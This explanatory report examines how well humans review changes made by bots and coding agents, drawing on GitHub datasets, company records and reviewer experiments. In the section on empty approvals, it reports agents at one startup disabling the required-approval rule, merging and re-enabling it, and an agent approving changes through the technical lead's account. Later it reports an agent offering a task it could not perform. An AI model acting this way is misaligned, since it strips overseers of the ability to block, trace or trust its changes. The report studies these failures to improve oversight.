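# Effective human review of automated code and configuration changes

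## What does it mean to approve a change made by a machine?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to software before it takes effect. The reviewer reads the change, asks questions, may demand corrections, and then approves or rejects it. For most of the practice's history the author was a colleague, but now it is often a program, such as a bot that updates third-party components, a tool that rewrites old code in a newer form, or a coding agent (an AI system that edits files, runs commands and proposes changes with some independence). Approval may then be the only work left to a human, who may give it after careful thought or with almost none.

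### One change, from proposal to production

Take an invented online shop whose checkout fails whenever the payment company is slow to answer. A developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The shop keeps its files in a version control system, usually Git, which stores every past version along with who changed what and when. The agent starts a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the main one untouched. It edits one line and saves the result as a commit, a snapshot with an author, a date and a short message. A display of the differences between the old and the new version is a diff, and this one is short:

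```
 payment:
   retries: 2
-  timeout_seconds: 5
+  timeout_seconds: 30
```

The minus sign marks the line being removed, and the plus sign marks the line that replaces it. The shop will now wait up to 30 seconds for an answer instead of five.

A configuration file holds the settings that a program reads when it runs. Many teams keep these files under version control, together with descriptions of their whole infrastructure, including how many servers to run and which networks may reach the database. A tool then makes the real machines match the text. This practice is called configuration as code. It means that an edit to a text file can open a firewall or delete a database, but also that people can review the edit like any other.

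Next the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its branch into the main one. On GitHub, a widely used host for shared code, the reviewer can see a description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, the diff, and a merge status that lists any missing approvals, according to GitHub's *Pull requests*. The checks include automated tests, small programs that run the software and compare what it does with what it should do. The shop's checks all pass, but no test simulates a failure that a reviewer who knows the system might think of: on a busy evening the payment company stalls, every waiting customer holds a connection open for 30 seconds, and the shop runs out of connections.

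Once the reviewer approves, a person or an agent merges the branch. Deployment then puts the new version on the machines that customers use. What happens between merging and deployment varies a good deal. At Bashi AI, a London startup whose technical lead wrote *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), a push to the production branch deploys automatically. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a longer process for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. AI reviewers read each change first, and a classifier decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. A queue then repeats the checks against the latest main version. Anthropic's employees get the result before the public does, and the team can turn a feature off or revert the change if something breaks.

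### From inspection meetings to agents

Code review began as a meeting. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a team of about four with fixed roles, led by a moderator who ideally came from an unrelated project. A reader paraphrased the work aloud until the group had covered every piece of logic. Sessions lasted at most two hours because the team became worse at finding errors after that. The moderator later confirmed that the authors had resolved each problem. For one insurance program of 4,439 statements, inspections of the design and the code found 82 percent of all errors known after six months of use. But a full cycle took four people a combined 90 to 100 hours or so, and few organisations kept it up. According to *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018), open-source projects circulated edits by email until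 the late 2000s, when web tools took over. Between January 2014 and July 2016, more than 25,000 developers at Google put some 20,000 changes through such a tool on an average workday, typically with a single reviewer each. Dependency bots then began submitting changes for review, opening a pull request when a third-party component had a new version, and coding agents later submitted many more. Of 786 pull requests merged at Bashi AI between July and October 2026, a dependency bot opened 63, and Manji links 657 to agents.

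Before coding agents, review kept pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, which Osmani (2026) calls a happy accident in *Agentic Code Review*. Agents removed that advantage. Wang reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September.

Code review has always had purposes besides catching errors. Google introduced it to make developers write code that other developers could understand. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44 percent ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. Yet only 14 percent of the 570 review comments it classified concerned defects, and most of those were small logic errors. Reviewers were also spreading knowledge of the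 code, keeping the team aware of its direction, and making sure that nobody changed the product in secret. Review also provides accountability. Bashi AI, for example, wanted its approvals as evidence for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company controls its systems.

Some of these benefits seem to be weakening. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational software company. Among those asked to compare review now with review before AI-assisted authoring, 62 percent agreed that it felt less like a chance to mentor, and 19 percent disagreed. Answers on whether review still helps people keep up with the code base were too evenly split to show a change. A reviewer can learn from a change, or put their name to it, without making a bad change any less likely to get through,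 so success at these other purposes is not evidence that review protects the software.

### Three things a person may have to approve

A machine-made change is easiest to review when it arrives as a finished pull request. The reviewer can see the whole proposal and leave it until tomorrow, and rejecting it does little harm because the change has not been applied yet.

Approving a configuration rollout means deciding to apply new settings to a live system. The text may have passed review days earlier, so the reviewer now needs to consider how it would affect the machines in their current state. A dry run, which computes a preview of the change, may show this. An operator might also apply a new setting, such as a 30-second limit, to one server, watch it for an hour, and then approve the rest. Some rollouts can't be tried this way because their effects can't be reversed. For example, if a tool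 deletes a database, restoring the previous configuration does not bring back the data.

A permission prompt interrupts an agent's work so that a person can approve or reject one action, such as a command that restarts the payment service. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a loop in which an agent reads and writes files, runs commands and tests, and repeats until it meets the goal or a stopping condition applies. Any pass through this loop can produce a prompt, so a single task may produce dozens. The person sees a command, perhaps with a line of explanation, and usually has to infer the plan it belongs to. If the person approves, the command runs at once, with no later test or merge to catch a mistake.

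### When an approval is empty

When someone approves a change, GitHub records an account, a revision, a state and a time, as Manji notes, but not what the reviewer saw or understood. Many agent-written pull requests have no recorded human review, though *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cautions that its counts may miss maintainers who inspected a pull request without leaving a record. An approval step can stop a bad change only if the display shows the change accurately, the reviewer understands it, the reviewer has the time and power to refuse it, and what runs is what the reviewer approved.

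The display a reviewer relies on can be wrong. At Bashi AI on 1 October 2026, a script read the wrong status field and logged four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth was merged before any test run had started. Even a careful reviewer working from that log would have judged the four changes on false information. Correct displays can also disagree. GitHub warns that two of its pages may show different diffs for the same pair of branches, because each can start from a different point in their history.

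A reviewer can see every line of a change and still not understand what it will do. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix to a mail product that solved the reported problem but broke the way people view their mail nearly all of the time. The team noticed only after the code was merged, because the diff showed the changed lines and someone had to work out their effect. Bacchelli and Bird found the same difficulty well before coding agents existed. Their interviewees named understanding the change as the main challenge of review, and the programmers they surveyed rated finding defects as the task that requires the most understanding.

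The third condition fails most plainly when the decision comes too late. During a security clean-up at Bashi AI around the end of September, agents repeatedly switched off the rule that required approval, merged changes, and switched it back on. Of the 17 merges that broke company policy then, 13 were approved only after the merge, when a refusal could no longer keep the change out. A reviewer can also lack the power to make an approval conditional. One engineer there approved two pull requests "with one precondition", but the platform recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged with the precondition unmet. Reviewers can also be short of time. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 41 percent of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time. One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review".

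Finally, the running version can differ from the one the reviewer approved. In its first ten weeks, Bashi AI merged 22 changes using approvals of an earlier revision, because administrators could override the mismatch. Digests, which identify exact content, and signatures, which reveal tampering, can prevent this.

All four conditions depend on a person having approved the change, and that can also be in doubt. Excluding dependency updates, all 263 merges into Bashi AI's main branch from 3 October onward had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only such approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. Manji had made the decision behind some of the approvals submitted this way and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which.

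### The test for a perfunctory approval

Developers call it rubber-stamping when a reviewer approves a change as a formality. An approval is a rubber stamp if the reviewer would not have refused the change had it been bad, even when the change happens to be fine. This is a better test than the speed of the approval, which is a poor guide.

Suppose an agent corrects a misspelt word in a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores. The reviewer looks at the one changed line for three seconds and approves it. The approval is sound because the reviewer would have noticed and stopped if the diff had also changed a working line. A quick approval can also be sound when a reviewer has to approve a pull request again because its branch has been brought up to date, as long as something reliable has confirmed that the diff is the same. One of Bashi AI's engineers said this took "close to zero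 effort" when the diff had not changed.

But a small change is not always trivial. The shop's timeout is also a single line, and a three-second look at it would miss the lost connections. *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness* (Yu, Cogo and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar, invented example. Alice, short of time, saves her attention for the largest submissions and quickly approves a ten-line fix from a junior colleague. The file has a long record of bugs, the colleague has never worked on it, and the fix introduces a new bug. Long reviews can also fail the test. A senior developer at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird about reviewers who commented on formatting but missed security problems in the same code. The answer therefore depends on the kind of fault. A reviewer may reliably reject a badly named variable but approve a change that leaks customer data.

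The test does not require a person to read every line, and opinion is currently divided on whether someone should. Monperrus argues that compulsory human review of agents' code turns into rubber-stamping because the code looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Monperrus would have agents do the reviewing and people keep the high-risk, novel and regulated cases. The paper draws on earlier studies and runs no experiment of its own, so its account of how reviewers treat agents' code is closer to a prediction than a measurement. Allspaw (2026) replies in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection* that when an experienced engineer says "I don't understand this", the confusion is itself a finding, which a language model cannot supply because it can process any code. This is a good point, but the confusion helps only if the engineer was trying to understand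 the code and withholds approval when they can't.

In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) no longer requires a person to read all the code, but still requires a person to own the decision to ship it. Osmani also co-wrote the Anthropic account of the Claude Code team's practice, so the two sources are not independent. Ownership identifies whom to ask about a change afterwards, but it does not by itself make that person more likely to reject a bad change.

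Two engineers at Bashi AI told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something outside the diff, such as real data or boundary values. This is slim evidence because it comes from two people at one company. One of them, who reads "a good part of the diff, but not every line", ran an agent's new test five times on a local machine. It failed three times, although the automated checks had passed, and the fix went in before the merge.

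## How much human review do machine-made changes receive?

Most of what researchers know about the review of agents' code comes from GitHub, where the history of public pull requests is open to anyone. Their estimates of the share of agent pull requests that get no human review range from about 12 to 84 percent. The estimates vary so much because researchers sampled different projects at different times and defined "reviewer" differently. Fewer researchers have had access to company records, which are better evidence of whether reviewers can keep up.

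### One dataset, two answers

Many of the studies draw on AIDev, a dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests labeled to separate agents' work from people's. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* examined 33,596 agent pull requests from code repositories that at least 100 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked). It found that 61 percent had no recorded review, 23 percent were reviewed only by AI agents, and 16 percent had some visible human involvement in the review.

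The paper then compared agent and human pull requests within the repositories where AIDev has both. In those repositories, 71 percent of 9,616 agent pull requests had a review, against 65 percent of 5,574 human ones, though the comparison did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. The paper's earlier figure is so different because it includes many other repositories. Those had 23,980 agent pull requests, and about 74 percent had no review, compared with 29 percent in the shared repositories. Some of these other projects may consist of one person directing an agent, with no colleague to review the changes. But AIDev holds only a sample of human pull requests, so it can miss other people who worked on a project.

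However, among reviewed pull requests, 25 percent of those written by humans had human reviewers and no AI reviewer, compared with only 8 percent of those written by agents. People took part in about 30 percent of all agent pull requests in these repositories and 31 percent of all human ones, but they did different work. Instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed style check, made up 26 percent of human comments on agent pull requests and less than 2 percent of those on human ones.

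### Who counts as a reviewer?

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, added human pull requests from the same repositories and period to the AIDev dataset. Of the 19,263 merged pull requests that people had opened with an agent's help, 79 percent had no comment or review from anyone other than the creator or a bot, compared with 20 percent of the 140,042 that people had opened without an agent. Among contributors who had no lines of their own in the code base, the shares were 87 percent with an agent's help and 23 percent without. Gao and colleagues suspect that people were using agents for easy tasks, but they did not test this.

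The result reverses for merged pull requests that an agent opened through its own bot account. Only 83 of 4,751, or 1.7 percent, had no human comment or review. The counting rule, which excludes anything a pull request's creator does, probably explains this better than a real difference in how often projects review agents' work. When a developer asks a bot to open a pull request, the bot is the creator, so the developer's comments count as outside feedback. When the developer opens the same pull request from their own account, their review does not count, even if they read every line before submitting it.

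Many agent pull requests seem to involve only one person. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), another analysis of AIDev, found that submitters had themselves merged 78 percent of the merged agent pull requests and 58 percent of the merged human ones. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that 79 percent of agent pull requests in version 5 of AIDev merged without any outside comment or review, compared with 49 percent in a second dataset, MOSAIC-3M. OpenAI's Codex accounted for 90 percent of these unreviewed merges in AIDev, so the 79 percent figure mostly reflects how people use one agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests that people may be giving Codex simpler and better-defined tasks.

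Developers merging their own agents' work can't be the whole explanation, though. Among contributors whom *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* classes as unprivileged, 83 percent of human pull requests had an outside review, compared with 64 percent of agent pull requests. The paper also has rare data on infrastructure. In 687 matched pairs, agent pull requests that changed both deployment infrastructure and application code merged silently 43 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for their matches. Reviewers seem a little more careful with infrastructure, but the silent merges still closed in a median of 26 minutes.

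### Has review caught up since 2025?

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, followed 2,860 public repositories with both agent and human pull requests up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the rate for human pull requests, which held steady at about 14 percent. The share of repositories that merged every agent pull request unreviewed also fell, from 34 percent to 13 percent. Projects that still skipped some reviews seemed to choose which changes to review based on risk. They merged 69 percent of agents' test changes without review, but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes.

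The improvement is less clear than it looks, because this count includes pull requests where the only person who commented was the author, usually the developer who had invoked the agent. Averaged across projects for the whole period, these made up 40 percent of agent pull requests and 22 percent of human ones. A second person took part in 25 percent of agent pull requests and 48 percent of human ones. If the agent is considered the author, the developer who invoked it is an independent reviewer, and about 66 percent of agent pull requests had independent review, a higher share than for human ones. If the agent is considered a tool, the developer was reviewing their own work, and only the 25 percent with a second person had independent review.

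Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible. The second seems safer for catching bad changes. The developer who asked an agent to fix the shop's failing checkout can read the diff with fresh eyes because they did not write it. But if they never considered that the shop might run out of connections, nobody else is there to think of it.

Changes can also get less scrutiny even as more of them are reviewed. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), the rate at which 400 repeat reviewers approved agents' pull requests rose by 14.5 percentage points as the reviewers gained experience.

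### What do silence and comments show?

People were approving each other's code without comment before agents wrote much of it. *Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large projects and found comment-free reviews on 64.7 percent of them. An LGTM smell is a superficial review, named after the approval "looks good to me". Manual inspection found this smell 3.5 times as often in comment-free reviews as in reviews with comments. A lack of comments is therefore a warning sign, but some reviewers who left none had reviewed the code properly.

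The same study found that pull requests reviewed without comments had more commits after approval, so the reviewer may not have seen the final version. It found no significant difference in how often developers reopened the related issues, the tickets that describe a problem or task. That is weak reassurance, because a fault can do damage without anyone reopening the ticket.

A merge without revisions is just as hard to interpret, because the change may have been good, it may have been trivial, or nobody may have looked at it. Lewis, in *AI code lasts longer than human code, new study finds*, reports that researchers at Japan's Nara Institute of Science and Technology analysed 1,664 merged agent pull requests from 197 projects and found that 75 percent went through review with no revisions. Lewis, who favours AI review tools, links this to rubber-stamping. But *On the Use of Agentic Coding*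 (2025) compared agent and human pull requests and found that 54.9 percent of the agent ones and 58.5 percent of the human ones needed no revision.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* classes every pull request without comments as unreviewed, so the 61 percent it puts in that category may include some that a reviewer approved without commenting. A recorded approval would not show that someone read the change carefully, however, because an automatic merge can leave the same entry, as Voss points out in *The Merge Is the Signature*.

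Comments are not much better as evidence. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* counts "lgtm" and "thanks" as direct human review because the researchers could not reliably separate such remarks from real criticism. Even a long comment may not show what its author read. On 14 October, an engineer at Bashi AI approved eight agent-built pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. Manji reports that review agents draft these reviews and the engineer checks the agents' findings, but the record can't show how closely anyone checked these eight.

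Comment counts can also mislead. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, and took this as a sign of more active reviewers. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) collected 278,790 discussions attached to particular blocks of code in 300 open-source projects, all of which already used AI reviewers. People started only 6,519 of these discussions by commenting on an agent's code. Those discussions were 11.8 percent longer than the ones people started about human code.

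Some of the extra length came from managing the agent. In one exchange of 16 turns, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it could not create one. The reviewer eventually complained that the agent should have said so "before you offer to do something that you cannot do". The first round of human comments ended in a related code change, without further exchange with an AI, in 47.6 percent of conversations about human code and 17.5 percent of those about agents' code.

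AI reviewers began more than half of all the conversations, and 85 to 87 percent of those ended after the AI's first turn. About a quarter of the conversations AI reviewers began about human code still ended in a related change, so the lack of further discussion doesn't prove that people ignored the comments. The study doesn't cover pull requests that drew no comments, so its figures can't be compared with the share of changes merged without any.

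### Can reviewers keep up?

The largest study of companies suggests that they respond to coding agents by reviewing more. Chen and Stratton, two Harvard economists, used records from Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes the November 2026 version of their working paper, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after they adopted agents, making use of the different adoption dates. Adoption raised the number of pull requests by 35.7 percent, the time from submission to approval by 56.1 percent, and comments per change by 38.6 percent. They also estimate that firms put 43.4 percent more labour into review and 22.7 percent less into coding. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

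Woodruff had written a few days earlier that most teams fall back on rubber-stamping, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper. Woodruff notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than others. The paper has no data on outages, but it estimates how much firms could gain by hurrying review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation, software output grows by 57.8 percent by 2031 if review keeps its current pace, and by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding does.

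*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled.

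| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review that included a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| a human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Silent approvals, those without comments, held steady as a share of all pull requests, so the lost human reviews were mostly ones with comments. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share with a written comment fell from about 44 percent to 31 percent. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while their silent approvals doubled. Reviewers do not seem to have reviewed agents' code less carefully than other code, and the number of changes is a likelier cause of the decline. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting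 for size. Those with the company's AI label were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they drew about 9 percent more human comments after the mandate.

The two company studies conflict less than they appear to. At He and colleagues' firm, the average number of human comments per pull request also rose after the mandate, even though fewer pull requests received a commented review. Reviewers there seem to have concentrated their comments on fewer changes, and an average across 655 firms could hide the same pattern.

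The decline in commented reviews did not produce a visible rise in failures. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-labelled change. This is less surprising given Bacchelli and Bird's finding that few review comments concern defects. Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the problems that people no longer did. But He and colleagues warn that their measures do not capture outages, undetected defects or code that becomes harder to maintain, so the decline may have harmed the firm in ways the study did not measure.

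Developers' own accounts are more favourable than that firm's records. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if buyers believe that human reviewers are overstretched. Of the respondents, 82 percent said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. However, 45 percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 38 percent said review had slowed since they adopted AI, while 25 percent said it had sped up. Few organisations seem to check what manual review achieves, as only 22 percent of respondents said theirs tracks defects that reach production. Manual review also did not always mean full understanding, since 58 percent said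 they understand what the code is meant to do but not every detail.

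## Do reviewers understand the changes they approve?

Reviewers often understand a change less well than their approval suggests, and they are more likely to accept a wrong one when the code is complex. Experiments can show this where review records can't, because researchers can plant mistakes, vary a label, track reviewers' eye movements or question them afterwards. Few such experiments exist, and *Code Review Comprehension* (2025) notes that little is known about how developers come to understand a change while reviewing it. Most of the experiments also leave out the detection rate, which is the share of bad changes in the experiment that reviewers catch.

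### Wrong revisions in complex code

The largest of these experiments, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026), had 385 participants. Each reviewed a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which is an edit someone offers in response to a review comment. Users of platforms such as GitHub can accept such an edit with one click. Some participants saw simple code and others saw complex code, and a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI.

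Because the revision could be right or wrong, Singh and colleagues could count two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong revision and rejecting a right one. An acceptance rate alone can't separate these. A reviewer could keep out every bad change by rejecting everything, which takes no understanding of the changes.

Participants accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that complex code takes more mental effort and leaves reviewers unsure, so they fall back on shortcuts and on whatever suggestion is in front of them. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that mistakes in complex code are harder to see even for someone who tries just as hard. A warning to slow down might help a reviewer who is taking shortcuts, but not one who has read the code twice and still can't follow it.

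The AI label had no statistically supported effect on participants' decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, would have led participants to accept more wrong revisions under the AI label, while distrust of AI would have led them to accept fewer. Neither pattern appeared, although a null result can't rule out a small effect or opposite reactions that cancelled out.

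### What does an AI label change?

There is some evidence of opposite reactions. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files averaging 77 lines. In two of the files, a header attributed one or two passages to CodeForgeAI, a fictional tool. The code came from human-written projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so any difference had to come from the label, not the code.

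Participants looked longer at labelled passages, especially complex ones. The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that took 15 seconds on average, and about 15 seconds (60 percent) to a harder 25-line passage. It made no meaningful difference for very short passages. One game developer explained that strangely complex code probably has a reason behind it if a person wrote it, but just looks strange if an AI did.

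However, the label did not change how far reviewers' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That conclusion may be too harsh, because someone who stops to think about each line also looks for longer without making shorter jumps. An earlier study they cite found that the longer reviewers looked at buggy code, the more bugs they found, but this could also be because people keep looking at a bug once they have found it.

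Khojah and colleagues planted faults in all four files, which could have settled the matter, but they told participants they would not assess performance and did not measure which participants found which faults. For example, one file contains code that crashes if a web session has no headers, the settings sent along with each request. A participant who noticed this fault and one who missed it could have produced much the same eye movements.

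The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used this prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven treated it as documentation, and two did both. The prompt, rather than the idea of an AI author, may therefore explain some of the extra time. Checking code against its prompt is useful, but it can't reveal a mistake in the prompt itself. If a developer had asked the agent to give the payment company 30 seconds to answer, the online shop's one-line change would have matched the prompt.

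Twelve of the 32 participants said they used different criteria to judge labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect sound logic and look for poor style, while those who trusted it less looked for logic errors. If Singh and colleagues' participants were similarly divided, averaging their results could easily hide an effect.

Earlier experiments also found that a label redirects attention. When Bertram and colleagues (2020) presented patches as machine-made, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests, according to Khojah and colleagues. Tang and colleagues (2024) had 28 participants check and repair code from a language model, with its origin either disclosed or not. Disclosure increased some kinds of checking and improved some measures of performance, according to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). This is encouraging evidence for labels,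 but the participants had to work out what the code did in order to repair it, and a reviewer can approve a change without doing that.

Huang and colleagues (2020) instead studied whether reviewers accept changes. According to Rahman and colleagues, 37 students reviewed pull requests attributed to a man, a woman or a machine while the researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. The students accepted pull requests attributed to the machine less often, but the association was small. The supposed machine author was an automated repair tool from before language models, so the result may not apply to coding agents.

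Labels may also lose their effect as agents write more of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends showing a change's origin during review, but warns that the label may stop standing out when nearly every change has one. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, half of the files had no label.

### Changing one's mind about a working patch

Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested people's preferences by deceiving them. The 93 valid responses came from 79 master's students and 14 professionals. For each of four real security vulnerabilities, participants chose the better of two patches. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written all eight patches. The researchers then falsely told participants that a person had written one patch in each pair and a language model the other, and let them choose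 again.

Participants switched from the patch they had chosen to the other one in 32 of 186 cases (17 percent) when their choice supposedly came from an AI, and in 12 of 186 (6 percent) when it supposedly came from a person. Students accounted for the whole difference, since professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases either way. But the 14 professionals are too few to show that professionals in general ignore the source.

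Switching made no difference to security, because all eight patches passed the relevant tests and the researchers had checked by hand that they could fix the vulnerabilities without altering the code's other behaviour. So although the experiment is good evidence of prejudice among students, it can't show whether the prejudice makes review any safer. Some participants may also have switched simply because they had second thoughts, since those who did not mention the source in their explanations still switched 9 percent of the time.

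For their first choice, participants tended to pick the patch whose fix they felt they understood better. One extra point of self-rated understanding on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing a patch by about 2.5, after accounting for their other ratings. But Iannone and colleagues did not test whether participants actually understood the fix. Readability and comments also mattered, although a readable patch with helpful comments can still be wrong. Of the participants, 86 percent rated readability's influence on their decisions four or five, and 82 percent did the same for comments.

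Professionals mentioned security in 27 percent of their explanations, compared with 49 percent for students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that professionals trusted the tests the patches had already passed, so they focused on other qualities, such as good coding practice. That was reasonable here because the patches worked, but it would be a bad habit in the online shop, where the risky change also passed its checks.

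These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments measured different things. Khojah and colleagues measured attention, Huang and colleagues measured acceptance, and Singh and colleagues measured whether the decision was right. A reviewer can look longer at an AI's code, like it less, and still miss the fault. Iannone and colleagues told people the source after they had chosen and then asked them to choose again, which invites a change of mind, whereas Singh and colleagues showed the label from the start and gave different labels to different people. The Singh result is the most direct evidence on whether labels help people reject bad changes, and it gives little reason to expect much from a label alone.

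### How well do people know the code they accepted?

Accepting or rejecting a change is only indirect evidence of understanding, because a reviewer can make the right decision for the wrong reason. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked people about the code itself. They gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web page with a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited their files and showed each edit as a diff to accept or reject. The other half had a chatbot that offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

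The students did not know that questions would follow. Each then answered up to 12 multiple-choice questions that a language model had tailored to their own code. They could see only the snippets of their code that appeared in the questions. Half of the questions tested recall by asking which functions or page elements the code contained, or which of two equivalent snippets was the student's own. The other half tested reasoning by asking what a snippet was for, or how a particular change to it would affect the page's behavior.

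Agent users finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, a gap researchers conventionally call large. The gap remained after Balepur and colleagues accounted for how well each student had done on the original task.

Only part of this gap matters for review. A reviewer has the diff open and doesn't need to remember which functions exist. Agent users did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was questions about how the page would behave after a change, which are the closest to a reviewer's job, so the study does not show that agent users are worse at predicting what an edit will do. But they were worse at identifying the purpose of a snippet they were shown, and a reviewer needs to be able to do that.

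Working code was a poor sign of understanding. Among students who used agents, those with weak web skills built pages about as accurate as those built by students with strong skills, but understood their pages less well.

In a second task, all the students extended their own page without the agent, for example by adding a reset button and a new way to win. Agent users did about as well as chatbot users overall, largely because they started from better code. Among students whose first pages were equally good, agent users tended to do worse.

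Students' scores were also related to how they handled the agent's edits. Some students appear in more than one row because they used several methods.

| How students handled the agent's edits | Students | Score on earlier skills quiz | Score on questions about their code |
|---|---|---|---|
| let edits through by sending another prompt | 6 | 60% | 62% |
| rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 68% | 66% |
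| accepted all edits at once | 20 | 67% | 66% |
| accepted edits one file at a time | 7 | 71% | 78% |

The seven students who went file by file understood their code best, but they already had the strongest skills, so the method may be only part of the reason. Their understanding was still below the average for students who had written the code themselves. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that careful review can't fully replace writing the code.

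Students also understood their code better when the agent had written fewer lines and fewer comments, but Iannone and colleagues' participants liked comments. Perhaps comments make a change feel clear without helping people understand it, although the programs also differed in other ways.

Some students saw no need to read the changes because they could see that the page worked. One said, "I didn't have to think at all." The students were directing an agent on a small game, and professionals reviewing a colleague's pull request might behave differently. Their behavior is still relevant because the developer who directs an agent is often the only person who looks at its work.

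### What reviewers say they do

Practitioners say they are much more demanding than the experiments suggest. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking matched questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. Sixty-five percent said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less, and 61 percent said they require more evidence before approving them.

| Respondents who would | Human-written | AI-written |
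|---|---|---|
| count their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient evidence | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| block approval while uncertainty remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| pause a review because ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents also gave higher priority to inspecting tests, checking the surrounding context and running AI-written code on their own machines. If reviewers really do all this, many would meet the conditions for a meaningful approval. But the first row is a little worrying, because many respondents rely on their own reasoning, and Singh and colleagues found that people's judgment gets worse as code becomes more complex. Running the code is a better safeguard because it can expose a mistake in the reviewer's reasoning.

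Records of real reviews show a smaller difference. At the software firm He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes drew only slightly more human comments than comparable changes. In the projects Zhong and colleagues examined, people's discussions of agents' code were only slightly longer. Reviewers can check code without leaving a comment, so these records do not prove that the survey respondents are wrong about how they review.

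The survey may have encouraged respondents to describe themselves as strict, because asking about both kinds of author draws attention to the contrast between them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), another analysis of a questionnaire about AI-written pull requests, acknowledges that some of its wording drew attention to particular situations, including low-effort contributions and stricter review criteria. People who answer such questions are describing a careful review they can imagine doing, perhaps with more time than they usually have.

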